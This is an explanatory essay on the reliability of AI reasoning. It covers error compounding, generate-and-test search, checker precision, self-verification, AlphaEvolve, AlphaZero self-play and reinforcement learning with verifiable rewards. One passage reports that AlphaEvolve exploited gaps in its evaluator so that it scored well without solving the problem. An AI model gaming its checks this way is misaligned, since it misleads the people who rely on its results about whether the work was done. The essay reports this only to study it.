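A derivation gives knowledge only if its steps are correct, and in a long one even rare mistakes matter. If each step is wrong with probability ε, independently of the others, the chance that all n steps are right is (1 − ε)ⁿ:

| Accuracy of each step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

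A chain of reasoning with ten times as many steps needs about a tenth of the error rate per step to be as reliable. Merrill and Sabharwal cite a 2023 finding that GPT-4 reasoned less well as problems required more steps that each depended on earlier ones.

How much damage a mistake does depends on the task. With the cups, one wrong line makes every later line wrong, because applying the same instruction to two different orders always gives two different results. Only another mistake could restore the correct order, which is unlikely with 120 possible orders. An instruction to arrange the cups alphabetically, however, would undo all earlier mistakes. A mistake in a proof can do more damage than one with the cups. If a false step contradicts the premises, every statement follows from the step and the premises together, so later steps may all be valid and still lead to a false conclusion.

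The formula underestimates how often a model that rereads its work will succeed. Suppose each step is right 99% of the time, and the model catches and redoes nine out of ten wrong steps. About 99.9% of the steps it keeps will then be right, and a chain of 100 steps will succeed about 90% of the time instead of 37%. The model may catch fewer mistakes if they come from a misunderstanding, because it may make the same mistake again when it checks.

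A model's misunderstandings don't affect a proof checker such as Lean, so a checked proof of a million steps can be as reliable as one of ten. But the checker works only on the formal statement, so someone still has to make sure that this statement means the same as the original question.

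## Search: generating many candidates and checking them

The rules of logic determine whether a step is valid, but not which steps lead to an answer. A model that can't work out the right steps can still try many sequences of steps and keep one that passes a check. Computer scientists call this generate-and-test. The model writes candidate answers one at a time until a checker accepts one or the budget runs out.

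This works best when checking takes much less work than finding. Trial division needed 24 divisions to find the factors of 8,633, but checking that 89 × 97 = 8,633 takes one multiplication. The difference is far greater for the very large primes used in RSA encryption. Similarly, filling in a large Sudoku grid may take a long search, but checking a finished one only requires going through its rows, columns and boxes.

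### How many attempts it takes

Suppose each attempt is right with probability p, independently of the others. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If a single attempt has a 1% chance of success, 300 attempts give a 95% chance of at least one success. In general, reaching 95% takes about 3/p attempts, where p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, so a p of 0.1% requires about 3,000.

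Pass@k is this chance averaged over a set of problems. Putting the average p into the formula gives the wrong result, because some problems are much harder than others. If p is 10% for half the problems and 0.01% for the other half, the average is about 5%, and the formula predicts 99% success after 100 attempts. The model would actually solve nearly all of the easier half and almost none of the harder half, or about 50% in total. After 10,000 attempts, the total would be only 82%.

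*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured pass@k on five sets of mathematics and programming problems, with up to 10,000 attempts per problem. Gemma-2B, a small model from Google, solved 0.02% of a set of competitive programming problems with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000. On SWE-bench Lite, which asks models to fix real software bugs, a DeepSeek model solved 15.9% of the problems with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best system at the time solved 43% with one attempt.

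However, an older family of models called Pythia solved none of the programming problems, even with 10,000 attempts at each. A language model gives every possible text some probability, so p is never zero, but it can be so small that even thousands of attempts are unlikely to produce a solution.

### What a choice can convey

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is at most k times p. If p is one in a billion, 1,024 attempts raise the chance to about one in a million.

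The same limit can be stated in bits. Choosing one of n candidates conveys at most log₂ n bits. For 1,024 candidates that is 10 bits, a figure the essay *AI Cannibalism Can Be Good* also uses, and doubling the number of candidates adds only one more. A long computer program takes thousands of bits to specify, so nearly all of its content has to come from the model that writes it.

These bits need not be new information about the world, since a number already determines which factors will pass the check.

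### Perfect and imperfect checkers

With a perfect checker, every accepted answer is right, so the chance of success approaches 100% as the number of attempts grows, provided p is above zero. A proof checker such as Lean comes close to this. A checker that never passes a wrong answer but rejects half of the right ones is nearly as good, because the search takes only about twice as many attempts.

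Passing wrong answers is a more serious fault. Suppose 1% of candidates are right, and the checker passes every right one and 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 candidates, it passes 100 right ones and 495 wrong ones, so an accepted answer is right only 17% of the time. With a million candidates, the figure is still 17%, because both counts grow by a factor of 100. Drawing more candidates makes the checker more likely to accept something, but the accepted answer is no more likely to be right.

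The share of accepted answers that are right is called the checker's precision. If the checker passes a share t of right answers and a share f of wrong ones, then

precision = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f).

The table shows the precision of a checker that passes every right answer:

| Wrong answers passed | 1% of candidates right | 10% right | 50% right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 17% | 69% | 95% |
| 1% | 50% | 92% | 99% |
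| 0.1% | 91% | 99% | 99.9% |

The same checker can therefore be trustworthy on easy questions and nearly useless on hard ones. It is reliable only if the fraction of wrong answers it passes is much smaller than the fraction of the model's answers that are right.

Checking twice would help if the two checks made independent mistakes. Only 0.25% of wrong answers would then pass both, and precision in the first example would rise from 17% to 80%. But language models used as checkers tend to make the same mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty checkers, reports that nine leading models together were worth only about two independent votes.

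Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) studied these limits in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, using HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. The tests that came with the tasks served as the checker, and a much larger set of hidden tests determined whether a program was correct. Most models wrote at least 200 programs for each task. Among programs that passed the original tests, those from weaker models were more likely to fail the hidden ones. As a result, several weaker models couldn't match a single attempt by GPT-4o, even with unlimited attempts. Most of this effect came from tasks with poor tests, so better tests would have reduced it.

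Stroebl and his co-authors also gave each accepted right answer a value of 1 and each accepted wrong answer a penalty. When the penalty was above zero, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even if computation was free. Tasks still unsolved after many attempts tend to be hard, and a program that finally passes on a hard task is more likely to be wrong. For some weak models, the best number of attempts was zero. With the 17% precision from the earlier example and a penalty of 1, each accepted answer would lose 0.66 on average.

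Tests can also reject right answers. Brown and colleagues ran known correct solutions to 122 competitive programming problems, and the tests for 35 of the problems rejected some of these solutions. One cause was that some problems allowed several correct outputs but their tests accepted only one.

### Voting without a checker

Without a checker, a program can choose the most common answer. As the number of attempts grows, each answer's share approaches the probability that the model gives it, so the vote settles on the model's most probable answer. Voting therefore works for a half-remembered birthday, because no single wrong date is common. But if the right answer has a probability of 10% and one wrong answer has 40%, a vote over many attempts will almost always choose the wrong answer, while a small vote might get the right one by luck.

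Brown and colleagues found that a small Llama model often produced right answers that their selection methods failed to pick out. On 128 mathematics problems, the share with at least one correct answer rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts per problem to 98.44% with 10,000. The researchers tried to choose the right answer by voting, by using another model trained to score answers, and by combining the two. Over the same increase in attempts, the best method's success rate rose only from 40.50% to 41.41%. Lucky guesses probably don't explain much of the gap. When the researchers read 105 of the model's correct solutions to easier problems, over 90% used valid reasoning.

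### Models that check their own answers

A model can also check its own solutions. Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025), in *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, had Gemini 1.5 Pro write 200 solutions to each problem and then judge every solution many times. On one problem from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, 124 solutions gave the answer 1 and only one gave the correct answer, 601, so voting would choose 1. But the model gave the correct solution a score of 98%, while the highest score for any other answer was 76%.

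Of 15 AIME problems, the model solved 1 with a single attempt, 4 by voting among 200 attempts, and 8 by checking those 200 attempts. It solved only 3 by voting among 1,000 attempts. The test is small, but the model was limited by compute on the additional problems, since it solved them without outside information.

Having more candidates also made the checking more accurate. A larger pool is more likely to contain a right answer with clear, rigorous working, which is easier to recognise as right. Comparing two solutions also helps, because the checker can look for a mistake where they disagree.

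Researchers call the benefit of self-checking the generation-verification gap. In its simplest form, it is the accuracy of the answers a model accepts minus the accuracy of all its answers. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured it in *Mind the Gap* by drawing 128 answers to each question. On small Sudoku puzzles, the largest Qwen-2 model was right 8.8% of the time, and keeping only the answers it accepted raised its accuracy by 17 percentage points. Three smaller versions gained essentially nothing, so a model needs some skill even for checks that are easy in principle. On trivia questions, the gap was below one point for every Qwen-2 model. Song and colleagues suggest that checking a trivia answer takes the same knowledge as producing it.

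Later work shows that this is not always true. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the name of a cure for a disease that doesn't exist. In every case, the models learned to recognise the facts before they could produce them. Further training on unrelated facts also damaged recall much more than recognition. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 showed a similar pattern when asked about past share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers. For a range of events, they could tell a true figure from a false one but couldn't supply it themselves.

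A model that recognises a fact in such a test may still be unable to find it by search. The test gives true and false statements equal weight, so a model that accepts 80% of true figures and 20% of false ones would do fairly well. But given 100 possible share prices, the same model would accept about 20 wrong ones. Song's trivia test may also have been harder because the wrong answers were ones the models had generated themselves, and so were already plausible to them. Updated facts also cause errors. When Davidson and colleagues trained models on a new answer to replace an old one, the models gave the new answer but often accepted both as correct.

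The benefit of self-checking also depends on how the model was trained. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) compared 37 models on nine sets of problems. Models gained least from checking their own answers and most from having a model of a different family check them. Two families of reasoning models, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1, gained almost nothing from a separate self-check. They already used phrases such as "let me check" in 96% and 73% of their answers respectively, so a further check may have had little left to find.

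Models also tend to accept mistakes like their own. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested six models on questions about medical images and compared only their judgements of wrong answers. After allowing for how lenient each model was in general, all six were more likely to accept a wrong answer if they had written it. But checking is partly a skill that training can improve. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) found that even small models became much more accurate at checking their own solutions after practising.

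How hard an answer is to check also depends on which model wrote it. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 models check one another's answers on 12 sets of problems. The checkers were worse at recognising right answers to hard problems, and worse at detecting errors by strong models than errors by weak ones. This matters for oversight because the overseer is usually weaker than the model being overseen. Among the models tested, the greater ease of detecting weak models' errors could also help a weak model catch up with a stronger one. When GPT-4o filtered the answers, a 9-billion-weight model came close to matching one three times its size.

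A model can make frequent errors when checking answers, even in mathematics. *Checking the Checkers* describes one that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers to a well-known set of mathematics problems and rejected 16.2% of right ones. At these rates, 71% of the answers it accepted would be right if half the candidates were right, but only 2.5% would be if 1% of the candidates were right.

### AlphaEvolve: search guided by a score

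A search can build on its best attempts so far if the checker scores them instead of only accepting or rejecting them. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) introduced a system that does this with computer programs. A user supplies a simple starting program and an evaluator, which is code that runs and scores each candidate program. Language models then propose changes to some of the better programs, the evaluator scores the new versions, and the cycle repeats.

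Keeping partial successes can greatly reduce the number of attempts a search needs. Suppose a solution needs 15 changes, and a model proposes each one once in 100 attempts. If the score rises with every correct change, the search can keep each one as it appears and finish after about 1,500 attempts. If the score rises only when all 15 are in place, the model has to propose all 15 at once, which would take about 10³⁰ attempts.

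AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969 needs. DeepMind reports that this took 15 successive changes to the program. The system also found an arrangement of 593 spheres in 11 dimensions that all touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping, a new record. Such an arrangement is hard to find but easy to check, by calculating the distances between about 175,000 pairs of spheres.

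In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. It matched the best known results on most of them and improved on several. In most of these experiments, AlphaEvolve wrote programs that searched for solutions within a time limit, such as 100 seconds, rather than programs that produced a solution directly. One slow call to a language model could then lead to a fast search through millions of candidates.

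AlphaEvolve did best on problems with a score that could improve gradually. One problem asks for cylinders that all touch one another. Counting the pairs that touch would give a near miss no credit, so the researchers based the score on the distances between cylinders, which worked better. Hints from users also made a large difference. On one problem, AlphaEvolve found much better constructions after the researchers told it how good a known solution was, without describing that solution. The hint gave it outside information without a search engine.

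A strong search will also find faults in its evaluator. Georgiev and colleagues describe a "cheating phenomenon" in which AlphaEvolve exploited gaps in the scoring instead of solving the problem. For example, a problem might require a function to be positive everywhere, while the evaluator tests it only at certain points. A candidate could then score well by dipping below zero between them.

Writing a good evaluator can therefore be a large part of the work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) found that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering which constraints and scores led to valid solutions, although Georgiev and colleagues usually needed no more than a few hours to set up a problem.

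The system has since spread beyond mathematics. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the system improved a neural network that plans the flow of power through electricity grids. The share of cases in which the network found a workable plan rose from 14% to over 88%. Google made AlphaEvolve available to all its cloud customers in July 2026 (Beyer, 2026, *We're rolling out AlphaEvolve widely to solve Google Cloud customers' hardest problems*).

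### Which subjects have good checkers

*The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) points out that this kind of search can reach only subjects that have evaluators, such as proofs, algorithms and code. Lu and colleagues found the same divide when language models did the checking. Checking helped most with mathematics, logic and Sudoku, and least with questions that depend on knowledge of the world. The table compares the checks available in different subjects:

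| Subject | Available check | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proofs | A proof checker | Very low | The formal statement may not match the original question |
| Puzzles, factoring and geometric constructions | Direct calculation | Very low | The calculation may only approximate the real conditions |
| Software | A test suite | Low | Tests miss some faults and reject some correct programs |
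| Speed or efficiency of a program | Measurement | Low to moderate | The measurement may leave out something important |
| Published facts | Looking them up | Low to moderate | Sources can be wrong or out of date |
| New drugs and materials | Experiments | High | Each candidate may take months or years to test |
| Legal advice, policy and management | Expert judgement | High | Experts disagree, and results may be slow or ambiguous |

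A subject's place in the table can change. Translating an informal proof into Lean, as OpenAI did with its Navier–Stokes proof, gives it a reliable checker. In drug research, a computer simulation can screen thousands of compounds before anyone runs an experiment, but a search may find compounds that score well only because of errors in the simulation.

Zenil and colleagues argue that models have made candidates so easy to generate that progress now depends more on deciding which ones to keep. In an afternoon, a model can write 1,000 plans for running a hospital. But a hospital can try only a few of them, and it may take years to find out whether one worked. Until then, someone has to choose by reading the plans, and judging them well takes much of the same knowledge as writing a good one.

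## Self-play and training on a model's own outputs

A search can find a good answer, but it doesn't change the model's weights, so the next problem takes just as much searching. If developers train the model on what the search found, it may learn to give similar answers without searching, and they can repeat the cycle with the improved model. In board games, this method has produced superhuman players given only the rules. Researchers disagree about how much it can improve language models, and one argument against it uses the data-processing inequality.

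### How AlphaZero learned chess

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero that also plays chess and the Japanese game shogi. Its neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the game's result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. The network started with random weights, so its first moves and estimates were worthless.

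Before choosing a move, AlphaZero simulates many continuations, using the rules of chess to work out which position follows each move. The search favours moves that the network gives a high probability, that have led to promising positions, and that haven't been tried often. The share of simulations that begin with each move becomes that move's new probability, and these new probabilities are usually better than the network's own. Suppose the network gives a bishop move 60% and a knight move 10%, but the simulations show that the bishop move loses a piece. Most later simulations will try something else, and the search might end with 5% for the bishop move and 70% for the knight move.

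AlphaZero chooses the moves for both sides in this way until the game ends. Training then adjusts the network's weights to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a),

plus a small term that discourages large weights. Here z is the actual result and v is the network's estimate of it, while π(a) and p(a) are the probabilities that the search and the network gave to move a. The network therefore learns to predict who will win and to imitate the search. The next search starts from these better guesses and finds better moves still.

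At first, only finished games provide a reliable signal. Once the network recognises positions a move or two from checkmate, a search from earlier positions can reach them, and the network can then learn from those earlier positions too.

Silver and colleagues used 5,000 specialised chips to generate AlphaZero's training games and 64 to train its network. After four hours, its rating passed that of Stockfish, which had won the 2016 computer chess championship. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, the fully trained version won 28 games and drew 72. It examined 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. During training, it also discovered the 12 openings that people play most, without seeing any human games.

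### Storing computation in the weights

Finzi and colleagues present AlphaZero as a puzzle for information theory. The rules of chess and the training algorithm are both short, and they determine everything the network learns, apart from the effects of randomness in training. So by the standard measures of information, AlphaZero learned almost nothing, which is hard to believe of a large network that plays better than any human.

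The essay *AI Cannibalism Can Be Good*, by the writer Gwern, argues that such training stores "not information, but computation". For example, a language model trained on records of many games played by the chess engine Stockfish can learn to play fast chess quite well without searching. The records contain nothing about good moves that the rules don't already determine, and a simple program could find the same moves given enough time. After training on the records, the model doesn't have to repeat that work at every move.

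This is distillation, which means training a model to produce directly what a slower or larger process produced. A language model can also learn this way from its own work. If it answers each question many times and trains on the best answers, its single attempts should get closer in quality to its best ones.

Chess has far too many positions for a network to store the best move in each, so AlphaZero had to learn patterns that apply to positions it had never seen. The trained program still played better when it had more time to search before each move.

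### The argument against closed loops

Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, apply the data-processing inequality to models that train on their own outputs. Let X be what the model should learn, such as which answers to a kind of question are correct. The current model generates some data, and the next model trains only on that data. The next model then depends on X only through the current one, so

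I(X; next model) ≤ I(X; current model).

However many times the cycle repeats, the models can't gain information about X. Random draws during generation or training don't change this.

An outside signal S changes the limit to

I(X; next model) ≤ I(X; current model) + I(X; S | current model).

The last term is the information that S provides about X beyond what the current model contains. Li and colleagues define an outside signal as anything that influences which outputs the training keeps or rewards and isn't determined by the model's own outputs. Their examples include test suites, proof checkers, fixed scoring guides and teacher models. But if the signal comes from a judge that trains on its own judgements, the judge's standards can drift, and the training no longer has an outside signal.

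Suppose a model guesses birthdays it knows nothing about, and a checker accepts the guesses that match official records. Training on the accepted guesses can add up to 8.5 bits per birthday to the weights, all of which come from the records. Without the records, the model would only learn to repeat its own guesses.

Li and colleagues also argue that a verdict of right or wrong can teach a model more efficiently than an example answer. If a theorem has 1,000 equally good proofs, training a model to reproduce a particular one makes it learn roughly 10 bits of information that have nothing to do with correctness. A checker that accepts all 1,000 lets the model use whichever method is easiest for it. Li and colleagues suggest that this is why models trained on verdicts often do better in new subjects than models trained to imitate, though they support this with case studies rather than a proof.

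### When the checker is already known

Li and colleagues conclude that training on generated data can improve a model only if an outside signal adds information about X. AlphaZero is a difficult case for this conclusion because the rules of chess already determine the best move in every position, which reduces the inequality to 0 ≤ 0 + 0.

The rules were new to a network with random weights, but they fit in a short program, so they can add only a small amount of information, and only once. AlphaZero used the same rules throughout its 700,000 training steps and kept improving long after a learner could have absorbed them. Similarly, a proof checker applies fixed rules that a model may already know perfectly, yet training on the proofs the checker accepts can make the model better at finding proofs.

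Self-play increases usable information. With AlphaZero's random starting weights, a reader who can run the network once but can't search gets almost no usable information about the best move from a chess position. With the trained weights, the same reader gets a lot. Computation made that information usable, as it does when someone decrypts a message.

Zenil and colleagues offer a simple formula for how search makes information accessible. Suppose one of n closed boxes contains a coin, and someone has time to open only b of them. On average, this provides

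log₂ n − ((n − b)/n) log₂ (n − b)

bits about where the coin is. With 16 boxes, opening four gives about 1.3 bits, opening eight gives 2.5, and opening fifteen gives the full 4. The boxes contained all 4 bits from the start, so a larger budget gives more access to the information without raising the ceiling.

Whether a training signal adds Shannon information therefore determines what kind of thing the model can learn from it:

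| Training signal | Shannon information added | What the model can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Known rules of a game | None | To play at once what it used to find by searching |
| A known proof checker | None | Methods that lead to valid proofs |
| Official records of birthdays | Up to 8.5 bits per birthday | Facts it lacked |
| Laboratory measurements | Depends on the experiment | Facts it lacked |
| A majority vote among its own answers | None | To be more consistent, whether right or wrong |

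Li and colleagues' inequality is correct for every row. Their conclusion holds for missing facts but is too strict for games and proofs, where a model can improve with the help of a fixed checker that adds no Shannon information.

### Imitation and model collapse

Zenil and colleagues make a different objection, which doesn't depend on the data-processing inequality. Suppose a model produces outputs with probabilities Q, and its successor, with probabilities R, learns to predict those outputs. The successor's average loss is

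H(Q) + D(Q‖R),

where D(Q‖R) measures how much R differs from Q and is zero only when they are identical. The lowest loss therefore belongs to an exact copy. If the first model answers 60% of questions correctly, a perfect imitator also answers 60% correctly. A real successor will differ somewhat because of chance and imperfect training, but nothing in the process makes those differences likely to be improvements.

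Self-play isn't a counterexample, because AlphaZero does more than imitate its own moves. The rules of the game determine who won, regardless of what the network predicted, and the search corrects the network's move choices before the network trains on them.

Repeated imitation can also make models worse, which researchers call model collapse. Rare outputs tend to disappear first. Suppose 1% of a model's texts mention a certain disease, and the next model learns only from 100 of its texts, chosen at random. There is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the disease. If so, the next model never mentions it, and no later model can recover it from its predecessor.

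Zenil and colleagues measure diversity by the chance that two random outputs differ. If each generation exactly reproduces the frequencies in N samples from the last one, diversity loses an average of 1/N of its value each generation. After 100 generations, 37% of the original diversity is left with 100 samples per generation, and 99% with 10,000.

Adding real data can prevent this, even if the share of real data shrinks towards zero, as long as it shrinks slowly enough. If real data make up 1/2 of the first update, 1/3 of the second, 1/4 of the third and so on, the model's initial error falls to 1% after 99 updates and keeps falling. If the shares are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the error never falls below half its initial value. These figures exclude sampling noise, which the model can also overcome if the number of samples grows fast enough.

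*AI Cannibalism Can Be Good* dismisses results on model collapse as irrelevant to real training because developers never throw out all their real data. Zenil and colleagues agree that replacing real data is very different from adding to it, and they cite studies in which keeping the old data prevented collapse. But their second sequence of shares shows that including some real data every time may not be enough to prevent it.

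### Training on answers that pass a check

For language models, the most successful way of learning from their own outputs is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes a group of answers to each problem, an automatic checker marks them, and training makes the accepted answers more likely. A common version gives each answer a score called its advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

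If 4 answers out of 16 are right, each right answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem, which may be one of those it most needs to learn to solve.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, asked whether this training lets a model solve new problems or only makes it find the same solutions more often. They compared trained models with their base models, the versions before this training, on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of problems, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9 percentage points more than its trained version when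 each had 128 attempts. In another experiment, single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

A made-up example shows how both can happen. Suppose a base model solves one problem in 10% of attempts and another in 1%, and training changes these to 60% and 0.01%:

| | Average success with one attempt | Average success with 256 attempts |
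|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5.5% | 96% |
| After training | 30% | 51% |

The trained model is much more useful to someone who wants a single answer, but it has almost lost the ability to solve the second problem.

Yue and colleagues also found that the base model gave high probabilities to answers written by the trained model, although this test covered only two problems. Distillation from a stronger model, by contrast, raised a smaller model's success rate both with few attempts and with many, so the smaller model seems to have learned ways of reasoning it hadn't been able to find by itself.

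Some of the benefit of reinforcement learning comes from models finishing their answers within the token limit. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 publicly released models with the versions their developers had started from. With limits of 4,000 or 8,000 tokens, 82% of the change in accuracy came from how often the models finished their answers. When there were enough tokens, most of the gain came from answering more reliably. Problems that the earlier version had answered wrongly in all eight attempts added at most 2.1 percentage points. Yang also checked 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, using more attempts or a reading of the solutions, and confirmed the result for only about five. All 20 models had started from versions that already wrote long chains of thought, which may have left less for reinforcement learning to add.

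### What pass@k can and cannot show

If a base model solves a problem within 256 attempts, it could already produce the solution, though someone would still have to recognise it. But an answer marked correct may be a lucky guess. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so blind guessing has a 23% chance of including the right one in 256 attempts and a 64% chance in 1,024. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) argues that results with many attempts can therefore reflect chance more than reasoning.

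Yue and colleagues checked for guessing by reading solutions to problems that the models rarely solved. The base model had produced at least one valid chain of thought for 24 of 25 such problems from a school mathematics set. The researchers saw the same pattern in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests, so luck doesn't explain their main result.

*Beyond Pass@k* also compares two hypothetical models that both solve 50% of problems on average with one attempt each. The first solves every problem half of the time, while the second always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest. With more attempts, the first approaches 100% and the second stays at 50%. A base model can therefore gain more from extra attempts than a trained model because it is less reliable on problems that both can solve. This larger gain counts as wider ability only once the base model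 overtakes the trained one.

Failure within k attempts doesn't prove that a model could never find the answer. No text has a probability of exactly zero, so a base model can in principle already produce any solution that training might teach it. AlphaZero's random starting network could also have played a perfect game by luck, but with about 30 legal moves in each position, the chance of choosing one particular sequence of 40 moves is about 1 in 10⁵⁹. AlphaZero still learned from training, even though its starting network could in principle have played the same moves. Yue and colleagues recognise this problem and rely on practical numbers of attempts, such as 128 or 1,024. Their results show that ordinary training often makes a model better at finding solutions it could already reach within such limits, but they can't show that ordinary training could never do more.

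### Training that goes beyond the base model

The clearest evidence of a new ability comes from an unfamiliar puzzle. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, adapted a 2010 computer game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. They invented a new programming language for the factories, so no model could have seen solutions in it. On one family of these puzzles, a model with 4 billion weights had a pass@128 of zero. Ordinary reinforcement learning failed because it had no successful attempts to reward.

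Sun and colleagues then rewarded each program for the share of test cases it passed. After this training, a few of the model's programs passed every test, though fewer than 1%. The researchers switched to rewarding only complete solutions. Little seemed to happen for about 450 training steps, and then the success rate rose suddenly to nearly 100%. The model had no teacher and saw no worked solutions, and the puzzle's rules determined every test result. Like AlphaZero, the model learned to solve problems that its starting version practically never solved, using a checker that added no facts about the world.

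On a separate set of tasks about bouncing balls, trained models could handle harder versions and some new combinations of familiar skills, but they did badly when a problem needed a different kind of solution. Training can also begin without partial credit. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) reports that mixing in easier problems let a model learn a task on which it had at first received no reward.

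*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL* (2025) helps explain why studies disagree. In its controlled experiments, reinforcement learning raised pass@128 only if pre-training had left room for improvement and the training problems were at the edge of what the model could do. Pre-training often leaves little room for improvement on common mathematics problems, because models have already seen so much similar material. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports that even incorrect rewards can improve a model on tasks it is already good at, but unfamiliar tasks require accurate rewards.

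The effect of reinforcement learning also depends on the training that came before it. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that reinforcement learning lowered pass@32 on school mathematics problems when it followed training on worked examples, but raised both pass@1 and pass@32 when it started directly from the pre-trained model.

In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) report a broader improvement on mathematics. In each of three rounds, they found problems that the model could barely solve, or not quite solve, in 256 attempts. They trained it on a teacher's worked solutions to 20 of these problems, then used reinforcement learning. Across five models, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points.

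Counting each model separately, the base models had left 538 test problems unsolved, and 226 of these became solvable. The number unsolved fell only to 350, so about 38 problems must have gone from solved to unsolved. The study also relied on the teacher's solutions, so it doesn't show what a model can achieve with only its own outputs and a checker. Some of the baselines are surprisingly low. One DeepSeek reasoning model solved no AIME 2024 problems with a single attempt, perhaps because it ran out of tokens. If so, part of the improvement may come from finishing more answers, as Yang found elsewhere.

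### Changing 4% of the tokens

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, examined where in an answer the benefit of reinforcement learning appears. They ran a small base model and its trained version side by side on the same growing text. Where both considered the same next token most likely, the base model wrote it in its usual way, with some randomness. Where they differed, a program inserted the trained model's choice. This happened at about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain from training. The table shows single-attempt accuracy on 120 AIME problems:

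| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% |
| Base model made to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| The same opening, with the base model's own favourite token wherever the two models differ | 14.7% |
| Trained model's token wherever the two models differ | 18.4% |
| Trained model | 19.3% |

The trained model nearly always begins with "Alright", and copying that word recovered about a third of the gain. The trained model also writes "Wait" far more often than the base model, but forcing the base model to write it at fixed points lowered accuracy to 4.5%. Pausing to check seems to help only when there is a reason to check.

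The fact that the base model writes 96% of the text doesn't show that training adds very little. The combined answers averaged about 6,200 tokens, so the other 4% amounts to some 250 changes per answer. At each of these points the base model preferred a different token, so its chance of making the same choice was at most one in two, and its chance of making all 250 was at most 1 in 2²⁵⁰. Many of the changes only affect wording, and other texts could lead to the same answer, so neither this probability nor the 4% measures how new the reasoning is.

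With 256 attempts, the base and trained models each solved about 61% of the problems, in line with Yue and colleagues' findings, while the combination solved 67.5%. The trained model's choices were therefore more useful than its pass@256 indicates. The combination's lead over the trained model is probably real, but its lead over the base model could be chance. Zhang and colleagues caution that these results do not prove that training created reasoning the base model could never have produced.

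### Why self-play for language models stalls

AlphaZero always had a suitable opponent, because the opponent improved whenever it did. A language model practising mathematics or programming needs a supply of suitable problems, and some systems have the model write its own. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, describe how one model in such a system can propose tasks, solve them and check the solutions.

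These systems often improve for a few rounds and then stall or get worse. In one, the proposer drifted towards trivial tasks, such as a program that returns its input unchanged. In others, it drifted towards tasks the solver couldn't do. In both cases the solver stops learning, because all its attempts receive the same reward. If the solver succeeds 1% of the time, a group of eight attempts has a 92% chance of all failing. If it succeeds 50% of the time, the chance that all eight get the same result is under 1%, so some systems reward the proposer for tasks that the solver gets right about half the time.

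Liu and colleagues argue that new data must contain more structure that the model can learn, and that difficulty alone isn't enough, since a model can keep producing moderately hard tasks that all require the same trick. They estimate this structure using epiplexity. They measured it in a system that generates three kinds of programming task: predicting a program's output, finding an input that gives a certain output, and writing a program that fits examples. The last kind contained the most learnable structure. But over rounds of self-play, the amount rose and fell sharply instead of growing steadily.

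They propose three remedies. The first is to exploit the fact that tasks are often easier to set and check than to solve, and then use the improved solver to produce better tasks and checks. For instance, a solver that has learned to write more complex programs could turn them into new exercises. The second is to give the model more weights or longer thinking time as the tasks become richer. The third is to have the system look for outside material, such as documents on subjects where the solver keeps failing, and build new tasks from it.

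Only outside material can supply facts that the weights and the checker lack. The other two remedies rely on computation, as AlphaZero did, so they can help only with what the model's existing information determines. Liu and colleagues ran small experiments that diagnose the problem but don't test whether the remedies solve it. They also acknowledge that learnable structure isn't always useful for the task, and that using easier checking to train a stronger solver currently works only in subjects where answers are easy to check.

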